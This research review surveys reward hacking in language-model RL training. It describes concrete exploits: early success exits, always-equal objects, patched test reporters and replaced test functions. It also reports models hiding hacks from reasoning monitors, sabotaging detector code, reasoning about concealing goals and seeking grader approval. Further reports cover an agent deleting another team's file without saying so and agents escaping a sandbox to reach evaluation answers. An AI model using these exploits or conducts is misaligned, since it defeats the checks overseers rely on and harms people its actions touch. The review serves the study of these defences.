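An audit can show that tests accept wrong solutions, but not that training on those tests produces a worse model. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) tested whether it does, using an experiment that Rajan's audit had called the natural next step. Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the criterion for success before collecting the data.

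The experiment used MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each. MBPP+, a related project, adds about a hundred more tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, a small programming model, on 250 problems using GRPO. One version rewarded programs for passing the original "leaky" tests, and the other rewarded them for passing the additional tests. The versions were otherwise identical, and each ran for 400 steps with five seeds.

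Before training, Zhang had the model write 16 programs for each problem. Of the programs that passed the original tests, 15.3% failed the additional ones. During training, the share of rewarded programs that failed the additional tests stayed at about 15%.

Zhang then tested both versions on 292 other problems, scored with the additional tests. The model trained on the better tests solved 0.20 percentage points more of them (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The upper limit for the harm was 0.75 points, below the 1.5-point threshold that Zhang had set in advance for treating the leaky tests as acceptable. This is a non-inferiority test, which checks only whether one option is worse by more than a set margin, not whether the two are equal.

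That margin is wide for this experiment. Training improved the models by about 2 points across the two sets of test problems, so leaky tests could have removed nearly three-quarters of the benefit and the result would still have fallen within the margin. The measured upper limit is more informative but still allows a loss of about a third of the benefit. Zhang acknowledges that the experiment could not reliably detect differences between 0.2 and 1.5 points.

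Zhang examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that had failed the additional tests and found that only 48% were definitely wrong. Many of the others failed because the additional tests were faulty or used invalid inputs. By this count, roughly 7% of rewards went to programs with real errors, rather than 15%.

The model also did not learn to seek out the leaks. The share of false rewards did not grow, and the model had made the same kinds of mistake before training. Zhang concludes that the leaky tests mostly rewarded errors the model already made. The share also did not grow for two other models of similar size, from the DeepSeek and Llama families, even in separate runs of 800 steps. The evidence is weaker for Llama because its longer runs would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

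The model trained on the leaky tests earned 8.4 points more reward than the other, with no matching gain in ability. Zhang's measurement before training also predicted where faulty programs would most often earn reward. On problems it had marked as leaky, 46% of rewarded programs failed the additional tests, compared with 2% on the rest. A developer could use the same inexpensive check to decide which tests to repair first.

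### Strong checks where exploits gain the most

Li, Wang and colleagues found in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (October 2026) that better checks made a very large difference. They used the programming environment from Wong and colleagues' monitoring experiments, in which Qwen3-4B can replace the function that runs its tests. They took a model that already used this exploit in 24% of its answers and trained it for another 40 steps. As a strong check, they ran each problem's real test suite on only a third of the answers that had passed.

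Under GRPO, an exploit gains most when few other answers to the same problem pass. If k of 16 answers pass and the rest fail, each passing answer has an advantage of

√(15 × (16 − k) / (16 × k)).

This is 3.75 when one answer passes, 1.68 when four do and 0.56 when twelve do. Li and colleagues therefore checked the problems with the fewest passing answers first. The table shows how often the model used the exploit in the last ten steps. Each method had three seeds except the last, which had one run.

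| Which passing answers received the strong check | Answers using the exploit |
|---|---|
| All those for the problems with the fewest passes | Close to 0% |
| All those for randomly chosen problems | 36% to 52% |
| Randomly chosen answers | 46% to 56% |
| None | 53% |

With the targeted checks, hacking almost disappeared within about ten steps. The targeted methods also used about half as many strong checks as the random methods, because fewer answers passed the ordinary tests once hacking had stopped.

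The size of the penalty mattered as much as the choice of problems. Suppose four of 16 answers use the exploit and earn 3.5 points, while the other 12 compile but fail and earn 0.5. If those four are caught and their rewards cut to 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the policy learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead gave caught answers −2.5, as far below 0.5 as the original reward was above it, which exactly reverses the advantages. When they checked the eight problems with the fewest passes at each step and cut caught answers to 0.5, the model still used the exploit in 46% of answers, compared with 0.04% when caught answers received −2.5.

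The method also needs enough of the passing answers to be checked. Hacking stayed above 40% when a tenth were checked, but fell below 0.3% when a fifth were. Results were similar in a second environment, a number puzzle in which the model can change the target to match its own answer.

### How both results can hold

The experiments involved very different exploits. A missing test in one MBPP problem rewards a mistake about that problem, which usually doesn't help on others. In the largest recurring group of errors that Zhang examined, all 55 wrong programs were different, so training had no single program to reinforce. But replacing the test function earns full reward on every problem, so each success makes this exploit more likely on all the others. Without strong checks, its share rose from 24% to 53%.

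The studies also measured different outcomes. Zhang measured how many new problems a model solved correctly, while the main result from Li and colleagues is how often it cheated. Like Zhang, Li and colleagues found no detectable difference between targeted and random checks in correct solutions to new programming problems. But the randomly checked models used the exploit in about half of their answers, which a developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed. In the number puzzle, targeted checks led to 5.3 percentage points more correct answers, though Li and colleagues ran the random method only once there.

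The overall leak rate is a poor guide to the danger. Zhang cites arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which the damage from false rewards depended on their pattern, not their frequency. This suggests that a developer with limited time should fix flaws in shared grading code, where one trick can work on every problem that uses it, before adding tests to individual problems.

Both experiments used small models. Zhang's problems were short and offered little room for elaborate exploits. Li and colleagues started after hacking had emerged, so they showed that strong checks can suppress hacking, but not that such checks can prevent it. They also assumed that the strong check was reliable, and acknowledged that training would push the policy to exploit any flaw in the check.

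### What a clean audit leaves open

Zeng and colleagues moved each grader into a separate environment that the agent could not alter, then ran the loop of attacks and repairs with smaller GPT-5.6 models. An attacker may find nothing because the grader is sound or because the attacker is too weak, so they then tested the repaired graders with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, with and without access to the grader's code. The table shows how often its attacks succeeded.

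| Tasks | Without the code, before | Without the code, after | With the code, before | With the code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench | 69.9% | 12.1% | 99.3% | 63.1% |
| KernelBench | 93.1% | 0.0% | 98.1% | 81.1% |
| SETA (automatically generated terminal tasks) | 90.1% | 35.1% | 98.9% | 74.2% |

Four out of five attacks on the repaired KernelBench graders succeeded when the attacker could see the graders' code, but an auditor without the code would have found no exploits. A policy in training usually can't read the code either, but it improves over thousands of attempts, so its chance of finding a flaw could be well above the success rate of attacks made without the code.

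A few failed attacks are weak evidence that a task is secure. Zeng and colleagues report that Opus 5 could originally exploit 295 tasks without the code, and that 201 of these withstood three such attacks after repair. If each attack on one of these tasks had a 10% chance of success, all three would still fail 73% of the time. A policy with the same chance per answer would find the exploit at least once in 16 answers 81% of the time, and GRPO would then reinforce it.

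Zhong and colleagues argue that the risk is smaller when the attacker and the policy are models of the same generation, since they are likely to find similar exploits. This is reasonable at the start of training, but Gaia2's agent learned its exploit through training.

Extensive human repair doesn't guarantee a sound grader either. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, another collection of programming tasks, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan then used Claude Sonnet 5.5 to attack 100 tasks from the new version, allowing one attempt with the tests visible and one with them hidden, and found exploits in 23.

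Different methods also find different flaws. Rajan had an AI agent spend up to an hour attacking each of 61 scientific computing tasks, and none of its attacks passed. For 40 tasks in the same collection, Rajan corrupted the correct results and ran them through the graders. Five graders, including one that checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, accepted clearly wrong results. The agent had attacked four of those five without success.

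## What AI developers report from their own training runs

Developers who train commercial models on many rewards at once usually don't know where to look for flaws, unlike researchers who plant them. The developers' accounts therefore show how they discover misspecification that nobody planted. However, developers choose which cases to publish and how much to reveal about them.

### The reward behind the goblins

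With GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to a reward for Nerdy, an optional ChatGPT personality. The Nerdy prompt asked for a playful, wise mentor who undercuts pretension with language. Creature metaphors are one way to be playful, and the reward gave them unusually high scores.

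OpenAI took several releases to find this. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked colleagues to include it in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but both words were still too rare to look alarming.

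A larger jump in mentions of "goblin" with GPT-5.4 led to a second analysis, which sorted responses by personality. The Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the mentions, so the word appeared about 78 times as often per response as it did in other responses.

OpenAI then used Codex, its coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. The Nerdy reward stood out at once because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. That percentage is a share of datasets and doesn't measure how much higher the scores were.

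Training applied this reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion without it. For example, if mentions doubled from 10% to 20% of answers with the prompt, they might double from 0.1% to 0.2% without it. OpenAI also describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for later models to imitate. A search of GPT-5.5's examples found many mentions of goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, although most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

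OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had the Nerdy personality. For Codex, OpenAI resorted to an instruction not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reprints the instruction. OpenAI doesn't describe the grader that produced the Nerdy reward, or report whether a model trained entirely on the filtered data stopped overusing the words.

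### Which defence would have caught it sooner

Adding more rewards would probably not have prevented the problem, because the Nerdy reward was already one of many. When two answers are equally correct and helpful, the other rewards score them equally, so the personality reward determines which scores higher. A slight length bias had the same effect on the housing association's equally complete summaries. An ensemble of graders for playfulness might well have favoured goblins too.

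Keeping the rewards separate still helped. With only a total score, OpenAI's comparison might have shown that creature words earned more reward, but not which signal was responsible.

Adversarial auditors would have struggled for a different reason. The fault was how often the word "goblin" appeared across millions of answers, which nobody can judge from one answer at a time. An answer with one goblin in it doesn't deserve a bad score, and OpenAI says that a single "little goblin" could be charming. An auditor could have added a creature metaphor to a set of answers and watched the scores rise, but would first have had to think of testing for creatures.

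Interpretability might have done better. Kocher and colleagues compared two models and picked out "chocolate", and the same method could perhaps have picked out "goblin" before a release. But it is simpler to count words in the answers of two successive models, which is essentially what OpenAI did in its first check.

The most promising candidate is OpenAI's comparison, run during training on every common word instead of two suspicious ones. It needs no access to activations and no prior idea of the flaw. But it would also flag many words that good answers contain for good reasons, so someone would still have to read the list and notice that the answers have no good reason to mention goblins.

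### A penalty that reached the model's reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of cheating. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the possible effects of accidentally applying a penalty for shortcuts to that reasoning also. Google estimated the effect by analysing an existing small training run, which was not part of any production model.

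According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the course of training, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

The drop in vocabulary would have misled a developer who tracked nothing else into thinking the penalty was working, as some rough arithmetic shows. Suppose the model began with 1,000 hacks and the 26% increase applies to hacks themselves. The number it didn't mention would have roughly quadrupled, from 112 to about 459, while the number it did mention would have fallen by only about a tenth, from 888 to about 801.

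In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is decent evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change, though it comes from comparing two runs. It also fits the controlled experiments in which policies learned to evade a monitor that fed into their reward.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the result to illustrate why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. It also reports that Gemini 4 Argon itself tried to game its grading in rare cases during training. Hiding the reasoning from the grader therefore preserves a useful source of evidence, but it doesn't repair whatever flaw rewarded the shortcut.

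### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

In Anthropic's best-known study of the subject, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) accept that some exploits will get through and examine what else a model learns from using them. They taught a pretrained model about the exploits, through invented documents or through its prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning in real programming environments from Anthropic's training of Claude, selected because models could cheat in them.

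One exploit ended the program with a success signal before any test could fail. Another returned an object that registered as equal to whatever the test compared it with. A third altered the testing software so that it reported every test as passed.

The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to misbehave in ways that no reward had encouraged. When the researchers asked it to work on code for a tool to detect reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. When asked about its goals, it often reasoned privately about hiding them. Ordinary safety training on chat-style prompts made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

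The remedy that attracted the most attention is now called inoculation prompting. The researchers added a line to the training prompt that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model still hacked in more than 99% of cases, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Their explanation is that a model learns from human text to associate cheating with other bad conduct. If the prompt permits the exploit, using it no longer breaks a rule, so training is less likely to strengthen that association.

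Giving a model permission to exploit its reward rivals all three defences in one respect, because it needs neither a better reward nor a detector, and the developer doesn't have to know which exploit the model will find. But it leaves the misspecified reward in place. A summariser that had permission to pad would still learn to pad during training, and the housing association would still lack a good summariser. In Anthropic's experiments, preventing the hacking also prevented the wider misbehaviour, so a developer who can fix the reward has little reason to choose permission. Anthropic describes permission as a backstop for exploits that other measures miss.

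It is also somewhat unclear what the permission removes. In a February 2026 post, Maxime Riché and a co-author argued that conditionalisation confounds results of this kind. A model trained under an unusual prompt may tie what it learns to that prompt, and then look well behaved in any test without it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argues more broadly that common remedies can leave bad behaviour in place but hidden until something in the context triggers it. Chat-style safety training had a similar effect in Anthropic's own study.

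Learning to cheat does not always lead to wider misbehaviour. Sid Black and colleagues' models learned to hack programming tasks through reinforcement learning without becoming egregiously misaligned. But according to InternetUA's report on agents that cheat (2026), models that learned to cheat in training went on to more serious misbehaviour in an Anthropic study from August 2026. MacDiarmid and colleagues chose vulnerable environments and supplied knowledge of the exploits, so their study shows that production environments can have this effect but does not measure how often they do.

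### Models that learn what the grader wants

Beyond learning particular exploits, a model can learn a more general habit of working out what the grader rewards and doing that. Researchers from OpenAI and the nonprofit evaluator Apollo Research call this reward-seeking, and looked for it in a real training run (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). In one of their examples, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of data suggests that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons that it should give an even number and answers 4.

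Reading such reasoning is a poor way to measure the tendency, since a model can act on a belief about its grader without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents implying that graders reward a certain coding style and that OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. If the first copy uses the style in 80% of its programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed the leadership's preferences instead.

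They applied this to several checkpoints (saved versions) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The gap in the grader's favour grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. The gap stayed near zero when the documents set other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership.

The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task turned out to be impossible without it. Whether it kept the promise varied with whether the invented documents had described a grader that rewards honesty or one that rewards finishing at all costs.

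A reasonable check supported the method. A version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed far less for a second hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, which matched Redwood's impression that this model had learned the habit less deeply. The o3 checkpoints came before any safety training, though, so their result doesn't describe the model OpenAI released.

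Reward-seeking makes the other defences harder to judge. Fixing a grader removes one exploit but does not stop a model from looking for what the grader rewards. Such a model may also do well on an honesty test because it predicts that the test rewards honesty. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend auditing checkpoints during training as well as the finished model.

### How developers use interpretability now

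Højmark and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety document Anthropic published with the model. It reports that a monitor reading the model's activations detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether its environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect its behaviour. A model can be aware of a grader without cheating, so the 5% figure is not a rate of reward hacking. But it comes from the training of a production model, and monitoring text alone might have revealed much less.

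In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives several reasons. One is that written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another is that models have misbehaved towards real people and systems, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

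Google DeepMind's interpretability team had described a similar turn a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025).

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one of Anthropic's newer tools, which translates activations into ordinary sentences. It uses two copies of a language model, trained together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation.

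Anthropic used this tool when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so, and the researchers corroborated these findings with independent methods. An auditor could also use it to look for thoughts about a grader. Unlike a probe, it doesn't require the auditor to decide first which exploit to search for.

However, the descriptions are not guaranteed to be true, because the training reward is itself a proxy. It measures reconstruction, not whether a description is faithful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions still became more informative during training, but Karvonen and colleagues found that a tool of this kind did not help with behaviour that nobody had planted.

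Lindsey is similarly cautious. Tools that translate activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now, then, developers mostly use interpretability to investigate and monitor models. None of these accounts describes a production run that included an interpretability signal in the reward.

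### Cheating rates measured from outside

Outsiders can't see the training runs, but they can measure how the finished models behave. Gray Swan, a security company, began publishing such measurements in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test has 25 scenarios, and a model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. The scenarios cover 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

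The table combines results from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* with others that Faisal and InternetUA give from the same test.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
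| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan defines cheating more broadly than exploiting a reward. Its definition includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

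A cheating rate also doesn't measure how serious the cheating was. According to InternetUA, a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A cheating rate would count an incident like that the same as the deleted file.

Reported cheating rates depend on the test and on how cheating is detected. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate on the cybersecurity tasks at 14.1%. Efroni (2026) warns in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* that human inspection and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and instead builds exploits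 into the tasks so that a program can detect their use. This makes the count more reliable, but it leaves out any exploits that weren't built in.

We couldn't use the table to work out which defence works even if every figure were exact, because the models differ in size, training data, reward design, monitoring and other ways, and the developers have not published everything they did to each one. The rates for Google's three models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing who trained a model isn't enough to predict its rate. A company could also lower its rate by not releasing the versions that cheat most.

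A low rate might come partly from reward-seeking. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which stops models from memorising them, but a model could still detect that it is being tested and behave in the way it predicts the test will reward. A developer would need repeated training runs with and without a particular defence to credit that defence. Such runs would be extremely expensive at the scale of these models, and none of the developers' accounts includes this comparison for a released model.
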